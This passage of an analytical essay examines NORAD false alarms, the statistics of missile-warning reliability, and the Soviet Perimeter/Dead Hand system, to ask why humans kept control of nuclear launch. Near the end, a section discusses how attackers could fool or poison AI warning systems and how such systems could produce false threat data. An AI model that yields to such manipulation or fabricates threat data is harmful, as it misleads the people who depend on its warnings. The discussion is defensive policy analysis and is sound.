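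Four months later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports, test data passed as real twice. On 5 March software matched a simulated missile to a real object. On 6 March an operator's mistake led a ground station in Australia to set a switch incorrectly. Generals were supervising the tests, staff recognised the errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

The failures of June 1980 led to a longer list of repairs. NORAD stopped using imitation attack warnings to test its lines and added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. It also installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts.

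Other changes gave people more to do. GAO's auditors found that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning himself. SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack, now usually had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors first. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that officers could override "any false computer driven indications of an attack", according to a White House fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980).

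Officers recognised the false attacks in 1979 and 1980 by checking whether two kinds of sensor confirmed them. Some later accounts treat this check as a lesson of these alarms, but Hart and Goldwater wrote that it had been a basic feature of the system "for many years". The new instructions only added a requirement that SAC make the check before the bombers started their engines.

The repairs did not end the false alarms. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, testified that "false events have not stopped". The computers at NORAD and the other command posts could still produce different assessments from the same data, and modern replacements would not arrive before 1992.

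The repairs therefore do not show whether officials would have relied less on people once the machines worked. Officials relied on people more in 1980, but the machines were still not trustworthy, so officials had no reason to consider doing without people. Hart and Goldwater assumed that false alerts would continue and that the country would have to depend on the judgment of the people running the system.

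### What the alarms show about officials' reasons

The most direct support for the reliability explanation comes from Brown. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown 1980), he told Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading signals, and that the Defense Department had "consequently made human safeguards an integral element" of it. He was drafting answers to public questions, so he had reason to sound reassuring. But in a secret memo after the November incident, he also praised the system's design for letting human judgment "override computer mistakes", and he is unlikely to have invented a reason he gave Carter in confidence. Hart and Goldwater agreed that in June 1980 "the human part correctly evaluated" what the machines had got wrong.

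All of these statements are about assessing warnings. Brown was explaining why officers check them, and neither he nor the senators argued that the president should decide on a launch because computers make mistakes. The two senators advised keeping the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from that of responding to it, because the two involved different considerations. The alarms are therefore good evidence of why people stayed in the warning centres, but much weaker evidence of why a president, or any person, has to give the launch order.

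The false alarms cannot have created presidential control of nuclear launch, which was already fifteen years old when the first one occurred, though they may have strengthened it. But the dates do not rule out that officials distrusted machines from the start, since they could expect a failure without having seen one.

Both sides kept launch on warning instead of planning to wait for impact, though Odom wanted to move toward waiting. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to build a command system that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". That summer Carter signed directives on keeping the government functioning in a war and on the use of nuclear weapons. The State Department's Office of the Historian writes that the alarms had intensified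 worries the White House already had.

But the option of launching under attack remained. Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, thought that planners had weakened an older safeguard by adding this option to the war plans in the late 1970s, because the president would no longer need to know that an attack had landed before ordering a launch. The Soviet Union also corrected its satellite system, by checking it against a satellite in a different orbit, and Russia can still launch on warning.

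This shows that neither government considered warnings too unreliable to act on. It still fits the reliability explanation, which is that warnings were too dangerous to act on *unchecked*, because both governments had people to check them. Officials who believed that human checks worked could keep the ability to launch quickly and feel reasonably safe. Their policy then depended heavily on those checks working in the few minutes available.

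The record of human judgment is less favourable than Brown suggested. People caused some of the errors, including the misplaced switch in Australia and perhaps the November alarm. They caught the American errors mainly by noticing that NORAD's computers disagreed with the sensors. A program can make that comparison, and after June 1980 programs did part of it. Officials credited human judgment, but some of the credit belongs to the second data path, without which the officers at SAC and the Pentagon would have had much less information. Petrov's reasoning and the doubts about an attack that made no sense are better examples of judgment that the computers of the time could not have supplied.

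Senators Hart and Goldwater were also not sure that the controllers who had recognised the false data could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray signals. They described an "air of confusion" in the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong.

The surviving record contains only alarms that ended well. If officers had believed a false warning and a president had acted on it, few people might have been left to study the case. So we can't infer from five successes how often people would catch such an error, and that rate matters as much as the accuracy of the sensors. Secrecy also limits the record. Historians did not know of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the government released Brown's memos decades later, and Soviet records are mostly still closed.

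Low tensions also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says they led officers to doubt the November 1979 warning from the beginning. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks a political crisis or a Soviet missile test at the same moment might have led to much more dangerous reactions. But calm was not always necessary, since Petrov's alarm came less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

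Some dispute that these were near misses. A commentator for Warrior Maven calls the claims greatly exaggerated and notes that no missile attack conference ever took place. Hart and Goldwater also denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, since many more steps lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. They are probably right about the June failures. Bowsher said American forces came "uncomfortably close to premature reactions," which is consistent with their view if he meant bombers taking off rather than missile launches. For November 1979, the lack of a conference is weaker evidence that the danger was small, because Brzezinski was about to call the president without one.

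## How accurate a warning system would have to be

If officials kept people in launch decisions only because warning systems made errors, a sufficiently accurate system would have removed the reason for keeping them. The accuracy needed depends on how often real attacks happen and on how the harm from a mistaken launch compares with the harm from waiting too long.

### The chance that an alarm is real

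A warning system can detect every attack, almost never raise a false alarm, and still be wrong in most of its warnings. This happens when real attacks are even rarer than false alarms.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how the two rates combine. Call the number of real attacks per year *a*, the share of them that the system detects *d*, and the number of false alarms per year *f*. Over a long period, real alarms come at a rate of *ad* and false ones at a rate of *f*. The probability *p* that any one alarm is real is therefore:

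*p = ad / (ad + f)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the system always detects it. For an alarm to be 99% likely to be real, there must be 99 real alarms for every false one, so false alarms must be at least about 99,000 years apart on average. If the system detected half of all attacks, this interval would only double, to 198,000 years.

The American system fell far short of this standard. Officers held six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983, according to figures in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). If an attack comes once every 1,000 years on average, the chance that any one of those conferences concerned a real attack was about 1 in 860 before anyone checked the warning.

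Once in 1,000 years is only a guess, since no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. The engineer Martin Hellman puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at around 1% a year, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that combined several kinds of estimate, puts the risk of a war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. Even if every such war began with a surprise missile attack on the United States, which exaggerates the danger, the system could have no more than one false alarm in about 26,000 years.

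A false alarm rate that is acceptable in astronomy would be far too high for missile warning. *GW-FALCON* (2026) describes a neural network that gives astronomers early warning of gravitational waves from colliding stars. Its most confident alerts include a false one every 10 to 100 days. The paper reasonably calls this rare, because the observatories the network is meant for should detect real collisions very often. If a missile attack came once every thousand years, a warning system that raised a false alarm every 100 days would produce more than 3,600 false alarms for each attack.

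If the chance of an attack in a crisis is 1% a day, a warning system's alarms will be 99% likely to be real even if it raises a false one about every 27 years. At the same chance of attack, about four in five alarms from the American system of 1977–83, with its six conferences in seven years, would have been real.

Leaders can reasonably take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but the 1% is a human judgment and may be badly wrong. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, cites 1983, when Soviet leaders for a time thought a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear strike. If leaders believe the chance of an attack is 1% a day when an attack really comes once in 1,000 years, and their system gives a false alarm once in 27 years, they will be 99% sure that an alarm is real, but it will be real less than 3% of the time. Better sensors would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the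 leaders' view of their enemy.

### How sure a leader would have to be

The figure of 99% also needs a justification. Let *L* be the loss from launching in error, meaning how much worse things turn out than if the president had waited. Let *G* be the loss from waiting when the attack is real, compared with launching in time. Launching carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L* and waiting carries one of *pG*. A president who wants to keep the expected loss as small as possible should launch on warning only if:

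*p > L / (L + G)*

If a mistaken launch and waiting too long were equally bad, the president should launch whenever an attack was more likely than not. But the loss from a mistaken launch, *L*, is surely much larger, because such a launch would start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. If the attack is real, a president who waits loses some of his weapons and perhaps his ability to order a reply, but launching would not stop the warheads already on their way. Requiring 99% confidence amounts to judging that a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as waiting too long.

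The rule assumes that retaliating is worth something once an attack is certain, which people can dispute on other grounds. If retaliating is worth nothing, *G* is zero and no level of confidence is enough.

Forces that can survive an attack make *G* smaller and so raise the confidence required to launch. If submarines at sea cut the loss from waiting to about a tenth, the required confidence rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the tolerable rate of false alarms falls to about one in a million years. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A country whose missiles might not survive has a larger *G*, so a warning system that is good enough for it may be far too unreliable for a country with more survivable forces.

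A president can also wait for part of the available time before launching. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies, ranging from launching on the earliest warning to launching only after impact. For each policy, they calculated the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond, and lowering one raises the other.

### What testing can show

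Before trusting a machine this far, officials would want evidence that its false alarms are rare enough, and the obvious evidence is a long period without any. If false alarms come at random at a rate of *f* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*fT*), which falls to 5% when *fT* is about 3. So after *T* years without a false alarm, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

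It therefore takes about 297,000 years without a false alarm to show a rate of one in 99,000 years. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of a real attack | *L* compared with *G* | Confidence required | False alarms no more often than | Alarm-free time needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | Equal | 50% | Once in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99 times | 99% | Once in 99,000 years | 297,000 years |
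| Once in 1,000 years | 999 times | 99.9% | Once in 999,000 years | 3 million years |
| 1% a day | Equal | 50% | Once in 100 days | 300 days |
| 1% a day | 99 times | 99% | Once in 27 years | 81 years |
| 1% a day | 999 times | 99.9% | Once in 270 years | 820 years |

Real warning systems do not last that long. In October 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of a warning series that dates from the 1970s, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Even fifty years without a false alarm would have shown only that false alarms came less than once in about 17 years. The replacements will have to build a new record. According to Collins (2026), in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*, the first of them should launch in late 2026, and ten more should arrive from fiscal year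 2029.

The 81 years in the crisis case would have to be years of crisis, since people and machines may behave differently on high alert. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 to 30 days, depending on how one counts. The computer scientist Alan Borning argued in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nobody can be confident in a complex system until it has been tested for a period in actual use. As far as was publicly known, the American and Soviet systems had never operated with both sides on high alert.

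Engineers can get around part of this problem by testing the components and combining the results. Suppose satellites and radars each report a mass attack falsely once in four years, and officers believe a report only when both kinds of sensor agree within half an hour. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong together only about once in 140,000 years, which meets the 99% standard. Establishing each sensor's rate would take only about 12 alarm-free years.

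This result depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If one in a thousand of the false satellite reports had a cause that also misled the radars, both would be wrong at once about once in 4,000 years, and an alarm would be only 80% likely to be real. Twelve years of testing would almost certainly miss such a cause. Notes by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) on a 1987 study by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, record the same concern about sensors that can fail in the same way.

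Barrett writes that comparing satellite and radar data cannot catch, for example, a fault outside the sensors, such as the faulty chip of 1980, or an event that looks genuine on both, such as the launch of a long-range missile with a conventional warhead.

In a crisis, a warning may also no longer need two sensors to agree. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in a warning when any two agreed. If intelligence already pointed to war, one faulty sensor would have been enough to give high confidence in a false alarm. With the imaginary sensors above, false alarms would then come once in two years instead of once in 140,000 years, and an alarm would be about 88% likely to be real even if the chance of attack were 1% a day.

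Some specialists still want governments to set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose a limit of, for example, 1 in 10 million a year, an approach borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power plants. Analysts would map each chain of failures that could lead to a launch, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Checking such a limit by observation would take 30 million years, so the estimate would be only as good as the assumptions behind it. Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think the attempt would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

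The reliability of human checking is just as hard to prove. People recognised all five of the best-known false alarms. But even if each alarm had a 45% chance of fooling the people on duty, they would still have caught all five about one time in twenty. The many smaller false alarms suggest people do better than that, though most were easier to dismiss. An official who cared only about reliability could not have proved that either people or machines were reliable enough, and might have kept people in charge because that arrangement had not yet failed.

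### Published estimates of a mistaken launch

Researchers have also tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead to war. Unlike the chance that an alarm is real, this also depends on what officers and leaders do. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data and assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

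Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model. It works backward from a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia to the events required for one. A false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the national leader, and the leader must decide to launch. For crises, the model also counts alarms that officers cannot explain before time runs out. The researchers gave each input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times.

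The median result was a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch each year, and the mean was 2%. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

These figures are weak evidence about the true risk. Only one false alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, is known to have reached a leader who had to consider a launch. The researchers' statistical method assumes nothing in advance about what a leader would do. After one case without a launch, such a method still gives an average chance of about one in three that the next leader would launch. The alarm rates come from 1977–83 because NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s. As a check, the researchers note that 37 years without such a war rule out only an annual risk above 8%. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any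 single number.

In the model, risk falls proportionally less than the number of false alarms, because officers who have dismissed fewer alarms have given less evidence that they can do it. This is partly a statistical effect, but crews who seldom see a false alarm may really be worse at recognising one. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% even with the same sensors, because officers would have more time to check a warning.

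### What AI could improve

Detecting the launch of a large missile is no longer difficult. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that the exhaust of an intercontinental missile, seen from a high orbit, produces a signal about 780,000 times stronger than the sensor's noise. A satellite would almost certainly detect it even with the chance of a false alarm set at one in a million per decision. At one decision each second, that would still mean a false alarm about every 12 days, but the signal is strong enough that engineers could set a far stricter limit. Random noise is therefore a minor problem compared with the errors caused by real things that resemble missiles and by faults in the computers that pass the data on.

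AI might help with the first of these by combining more kinds of evidence than an officer can absorb in a few minutes. *Out of the Loop Again* sets out the case that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Horowitz and colleagues expected in 2019 that well-designed automation would also give leaders more time, and time matters a great deal in Barrett's model.

In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for software of this kind, which would merge radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence into one picture of missile and space threats, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The system should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data. According to the invitation, existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, as a radar must do when a warhead travels among decoys. Telling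 warheads from decoys would help officers judge the size of an attack and aim interceptors, but it would help them less in determining whether an attack is under way.

A call for bids shows what the Pentagon wants, not whether anyone can supply it. No results from testing AI on missile warning appear to be public, so the nearest evidence comes from similar tasks. Satellites that look for wildfires also search for heat from orbit, and sunlight glinting off surfaces causes false detections there too. Operators filter out the glint with hand-written rules, as *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) explains. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) notes that the standard fire products of one American satellite series have high false-alarm rates, and that it is unclear whether earlier machine-learning models do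 better. These researchers have many real fires to learn from and can check detections against a second satellite.

### What AI cannot easily fix

Missile warning has no such supply of examples. Test flights show what one or a few missiles look like, but developers would have to train and test on simulations of a mass attack.

The search for radio signals from other civilisations has the same difficulty, since nobody has ever found one. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) tested a neural network built for that search with 15,000 artificial signals. The network missed signals with unfamiliar shapes and did worse as signals grew brighter, even on the kind it had trained on. It also accepted one family of radio interference about as readily as the signals it was meant to find, and a filter that removed these false alarms removed the detections too. The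 paper traces the false alarms to one design choice, which a better detector could avoid, but the researchers found the weakness only because they could make thousands of test signals of many shapes. Tests of a warning system could miss similar weaknesses, because a simulated attack contains only what its designers thought of.

A confidence score does not make a warning reliable, because the score can reflect only the explanations that the software can represent. According to Borning, when the Greenland radar picked up the moon in October 1960, the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty because its designers had not considered the moon. The Pentagon's new system is also supposed to attach confidence scores to its alerts. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, makes the related point that people can recognise a machine's bad outputs only if they have an independent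 truth to compare them with.

All the rates above assume that false alarms come at random, but someone who wants to cause one, or to hide a real attack, will choose the worst moment. A low rate of false alarms in peacetime is therefore little evidence of how a system would handle deliberate deception. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that an attacker could feed a neural network data designed to fool it, or corrupt the data it learned from, and that nobody knew a full remedy. They judged such systems too immature for nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, but the weakness remains. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds critical gaps in the reliability of the most advanced models under adversarial testing, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites extensive evidence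 that clever opponents can manipulate them. Both papers are about general-purpose models. A narrow system that reads only radar and satellite data would give an attacker fewer openings, though it would also have less knowledge of the world.

Combining sensors can also create the shared errors that the old comparison was meant to prevent. Lin argues that an AI system merging all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation supplies all the signs of a real attack. Someone had to look outside the data to recognize the false alarm.

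This is probably too strong a claim about 1979, since software connected directly to the radars could have registered that they detected nothing. Software that received its data only through NORAD's computers would have treated the false warning as real. If that software had also sent every command post the same merged picture, the officers there would have had nothing to compare it with.

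## What states refused to machines but allowed to people

Retaliation after confirmed nuclear explosions is the best test of whether humans kept control because warning systems were unreliable or because of a principle about who decides. Both superpowers planned for it. Soviet engineers designed a machine to order retaliation, while American presidents gave instructions to their commanders. In the 1980s Congress also had to consider whether a computer could be allowed to fire without human approval if it targeted missiles rather than cities.

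### The Soviet system for launching after the leaders were dead

The journalist Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onward feared "decapitation", an American strike that would kill them within minutes. They also had reason to doubt that their orders would get through. Aleksei Kalashnikov, former head of the science committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, complained that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles, while the service's own research institute estimated 10%. Both figures come from *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a study by an American defence analyst who interviewed retired Soviet officials as the Cold War ended.

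The Soviet Union built a command missile that would fly high above the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire by radio. Its silo was built to withstand much more pressure than the silos around it. According to Hines, engineers began designing the system in the mid-1960s and had it working by the mid-to-late 1970s. The United States had a similar rocket. Who or what would launch the Soviet one remains in dispute.

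Writers usually call a fully automatic version "Dead Hand" and the system in which duty officers decide "Perimeter", but some of the people who worked on it used the names loosely. The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained part of the sequence in an interview with KPBS (2009), and Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, supplies the beginning and the end:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff (the military high command) switches the system on.
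2. Sensors look for evidence of a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.
3. If they find it, the system tries to reach the Defence Ministry. A reply means that the commanders are alive, and the system shuts off.
4. If nobody replies, the power to launch passes to a junior official in a bunker.
5. Command missiles take off and transmit the order to the other missiles, which fire without any help from their local crews.

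Blair describes an exercise on 13 November 1984 that tested much of this chain. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message with part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station ordered a communications rocket to launch from a test site. Once in space, the rocket signalled to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing remarkable in them.

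### Four witnesses to an automatic trigger

Hines asked four men who had worked on Soviet nuclear forces about a trigger that needed no human decision, and their answers conflict. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the records of these interviews.

| Witness | Former post | Date and record | What he said about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | December 1992, from notes | It was in place. Leaders would switch it on only in a crisis, and then nobody needed to push a button |
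| Andrian Danilevich | Assistant for doctrine to Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff | December 1992, from a tape | The General Staff's planners had the idea, but it was rejected as too dangerous |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser on defence in the Communist Party's central office | June 1993, from notes | A leader would unblock the system, and sensors would then launch the command missiles |
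| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | September 1993, from notes | He designed it, but Akhromeyev rejected it and it "was never realized" |

Surikov gave the most detailed account of the decision. He said he presented the design to his director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved it. Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin had told Hines that the system existed.

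Nobody has fully explained this contradiction, but the two men had different reasons to distort the facts. Korobushin mentioned the system while arguing that American plans to strike the Soviet leadership would have been futile, so he had a motive to make Soviet retaliation sound certain. Hines recalled that Korobushin brought it up with some anger. Surikov, a designer, was admitting that his superiors had rejected his work, and he had less to gain from inventing that.

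Early in the conversation, Danilevich said that the Soviet side had built a system in which a missile, launched after a massive strike, signaled the remaining weapons to fire automatically. A few minutes later he said that nobody had developed an automatic trigger in practice. These statements seem to conflict, but he may have meant that only the transmission, not the decision, was automatic. Between the two statements, Hines had pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket, and Danilevich had agreed, saying that the missile was launched and the signal then went out automatically.

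Kataev's evidence also needs careful reading. He described two ways to launch a command missile, by direct order from the centre or through the sensors. But when he said the system was "definitely operational by the early 1980s", he was answering a question from Hines about the missiles, not the sensor trigger.

The dates are consistent with a system that ran for years under human control. Hines thinks Akhromeyev rejected Surikov's design after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, when the command missiles had already been working for some time. The exercise Blair describes took place that November. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command missiles, and that engineers designed the automatic trigger and perhaps tested a prototype. He found it unclear whether the trigger ever entered full service.

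Other specialists disagree about whether the system became operational with an automatic trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites the historian Steven Zaloga and Blair for the view that it did. When Blair first published his claim, The Independent reported that other experts thought it unlikely but by no means impossible.

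Even the accounts that put people in the bunker disagree about their role. In Blair's version, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and machinery does everything else. Thompson said the official in the bunker received the ability to launch. In an interview excerpt reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), the officers are a "human firewall" that the Soviet Union deliberately put there after deciding against full automation.

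All three versions include a person, but a crew under orders to launch whenever the sensors indicated an attack and contact with superiors was lost could prevent a mistake only by disobeying. Petrov did that in 1983, but he could see reasons for doubt on his own screens. Officers in a sealed bunker, cut off from every superior, would have much less to go on. They could try another telephone line or notice that the ground had not shaken, but most of what they knew would come from the sensors and the failed connection. The Soviet Union therefore reserved the choice for a person only if the officers were free to refuse. Otherwise, Perimeter differed from Surikov's system mainly in who pressed the switch.

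### The errors that Soviet officials feared

Surikov did not tell Hines why Akhromeyev rejected the design, but Danilevich gave a reason. He said an automatic system was "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war with unpredictable consequences". The speaker in the Daily Kos excerpt likewise said that the Soviet Union drew up plans for full automation but backed off because the decision to launch was too risky to entrust to computers. Danilevich worked for Akhromeyev from 1984, so he was in a good position to know the marshal's thinking, but he did not say who had decided to reject the system. He was also describing his own institution to an American, which may have led him to overstate its caution.

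Surikov said the sensors measured ground shock, light and radiation, and Korobushin and Kataev added air pressure. These instruments detected explosions, not missiles in flight, so the satellites behind Petrov's false alarm could not have triggered the system. The fear of accidents that Danilevich described was therefore not quite the fear that false alarms produced, and errors in early warning cannot be the whole reason for refusing the automatic trigger.

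A machine triggered by explosions can still wrongly indicate an attack. When Hines asked Korobushin about earthquakes, Korobushin answered only that the system was normally off. A warhead might explode by accident at a Soviet base, or the sensors and communications might fail together. RAND, an American research organisation, lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as a path to accidental war, separate from a false alarm in early warning.

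A rough calculation with invented rates helps compare the danger of an explosion-based system with that of launch on warning. Suppose the explosion sensors give a false reading once in ten years, the line to the high command fails once a year, and each fault lasts an hour. If the two faults are independent, they will overlap about once in 44,000 years. If leaders switch the system on only 1% of the time, a false launch becomes possible about once in 4.4 million years. Requiring several conditions together makes a false launch much less likely in this example.

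As with satellites and radars, the calculation fails if one cause can produce both faults. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow would shake the sensors and cut the communication lines at the same time. Something similar could happen if a conventional war destroyed communications while a single nuclear weapon went off elsewhere. Leaders would also switch the system on in just those circumstances, since they would do so only when they expected an attack. A Soviet officer who had seen the figures could reasonably have thought the risk small and still reasonably refused to take it.

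Another of Danilevich's remarks suggests that no sensor could have settled how to respond to an attack. Soviet leaders announced that they would answer even one American warhead with their full nuclear force, but in reality, he said, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". From about 1980 the General Staff accepted the idea of limited replies, but it did not write a plan for each case. Danilevich said that planners might develop a thousand scenarios and the real war could still follow a different one.

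An automatic trigger cannot hold that discussion. It launches the response its designers chose, whether or not that response suits the attack. This argument is about consequences, not anyone's right to decide, so it belongs with reliability. But better sensors would not resolve it, because it concerns the choice of a response rather than the detection of an attack. The argument has less force if an attack has killed all the leaders.

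Danilevich also said that Soviet officers had distrusted launch on warning because things such as flocks of geese caused false alarms, "so a new decision-making procedure was created, involving several individuals". The nuclear briefcase came later. Officials responded to unreliable warnings by adding people to the decision, as the reliability explanation predicts.

If the automatic trigger never entered service, the Soviet Union's choice fits the principle explanation, because it kept a person in the decision even after explosions had removed most of the doubt about an attack. But none of the four witnesses who discussed the trigger argued that a person ought to make such decisions. The only reason any of them gave against it was the danger of an accident. Mozzhorin and Baklanov approved the design, so senior Soviet officials had no shared principle against it, though Akhromeyev may have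 held one privately.

If Korobushin was right and the trigger did enter service, there is stronger evidence that humans kept control because warning systems were unreliable. He told Hines and colleagues that when satellites detected a launch, officers did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. The leaders then had to decide, and the system could carry their order to every launch site in 13 seconds. On his account, people decided while the evidence was still only a warning, and a machine took over only after explosions. That division follows the quality of the evidence almost exactly. It violates the principle that a person must judge each attack, unless switching the system on counts as the decision.

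Perimeter's reliance on duty officers conflicts with the version of the principle that reserves the launch decision for the lawful leader. A junior officer would decide because everyone with a better claim was dead or out of reach. The system also conflicts with the version that requires someone to be answerable, since hardly anyone would be left to hold the officer responsible. It fits only the weakest version, that some person must decide, and only if the officer could refuse to launch.

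### What living leaders gained from the system

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, defended it by arguing that it spared leaders a hasty decision on an unverified warning. A leader who knows that someone will retaliate even after his death can wait to see whether the missiles are real. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," Yarynich said in 2009, according to History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

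Perimeter reduces the loss from waiting and so raises the confidence that a leader needs before launching on warning. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis, mainly because they did not believe that their missiles and communications could survive an attack. A system that made retaliation more certain weakened that reason for haste. Yarynich's case for a partly automatic system is a reliability argument, because a system that responds to explosions makes leaders less dependent on warnings that may be false.

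The project's secrecy supports his view that its purpose was reassurance. The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter during the Cold War, and the speaker in the Daily Kos excerpt calls this a dangerous mistake, because a hidden system cannot frighten an enemy. It can still reassure the people who know about it. But the secrecy does not prove that this was the purpose, because it has other possible causes, including a general Soviet habit of hiding everything about nuclear forces.

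Soviet leaders also seem to have been less eager to make the launch decision themselves than the leaders'-interest explanation assumes. Igor Illarionov, an aide to the defence minister Dmitrii Ustinov, said that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted to take personal responsibility for ordering a launch on warning. A meeting of all the top officials would have taken hours, but incoming missiles would have left only minutes to decide. Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which officers asked Brezhnev to press a button to authorise a practice launch. Brezhnev went pale, his hand trembled, and he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said that political leaders then stayed away from nuclear exercises until at least 1990.

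A ruler can dread a decision and still refuse to let anyone else make it. According to Akhromeyev, the General Staff set out in the early 1970s to secure absolute control of the weapons so that nobody could launch without authority. But these leaders were not keeping the decision to themselves as a source of power, and Perimeter took no control from them while they lived. If Surikov remembered correctly, Akhromeyev refused an automatic trigger that would have fired only after the leaders were dead. That counts against the explanation that leaders kept humans in control to protect their own power. However, Akhromeyev was a soldier, and nobody has shown that the political leaders took part in the refusal.

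The Soviet Union's vulnerability gave it a reason to automate, and its survivable forces only partly explain why it hesitated. When Hines suggested that an automatic system with an off switch could at least help defend the country, Danilevich replied that the Soviet Union now had mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and several command centres that could each send the order. Planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Kalashnikov was less confident, and said even in 1993 that improvements to the central command system had not reduced the expected losses by much. Danilevich may have been describing 1992 rather than the reasoning of the mid-1980s, since mobile missiles were only beginning to solve the problem when Akhromeyev apparently made his choice.

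### American commanders in the same position

American presidents prepared for the same emergency by delegating authority in advance. Eisenhower's 1959 instructions remained in effect after he left office. Blair writes that variants of these arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed that they were still in effect. The conditions he names, a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, are almost the same as those that put Perimeter's officers in charge.

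He called the American arrangement a doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The comparison is useful, but the two systems differ greatly in who would make the decision. In the American case, senior commanders with staffs and some knowledge of the war would have to decide what had happened and what to do, while Perimeter would have left the choice to a junior officer whose information came mainly from the system itself.

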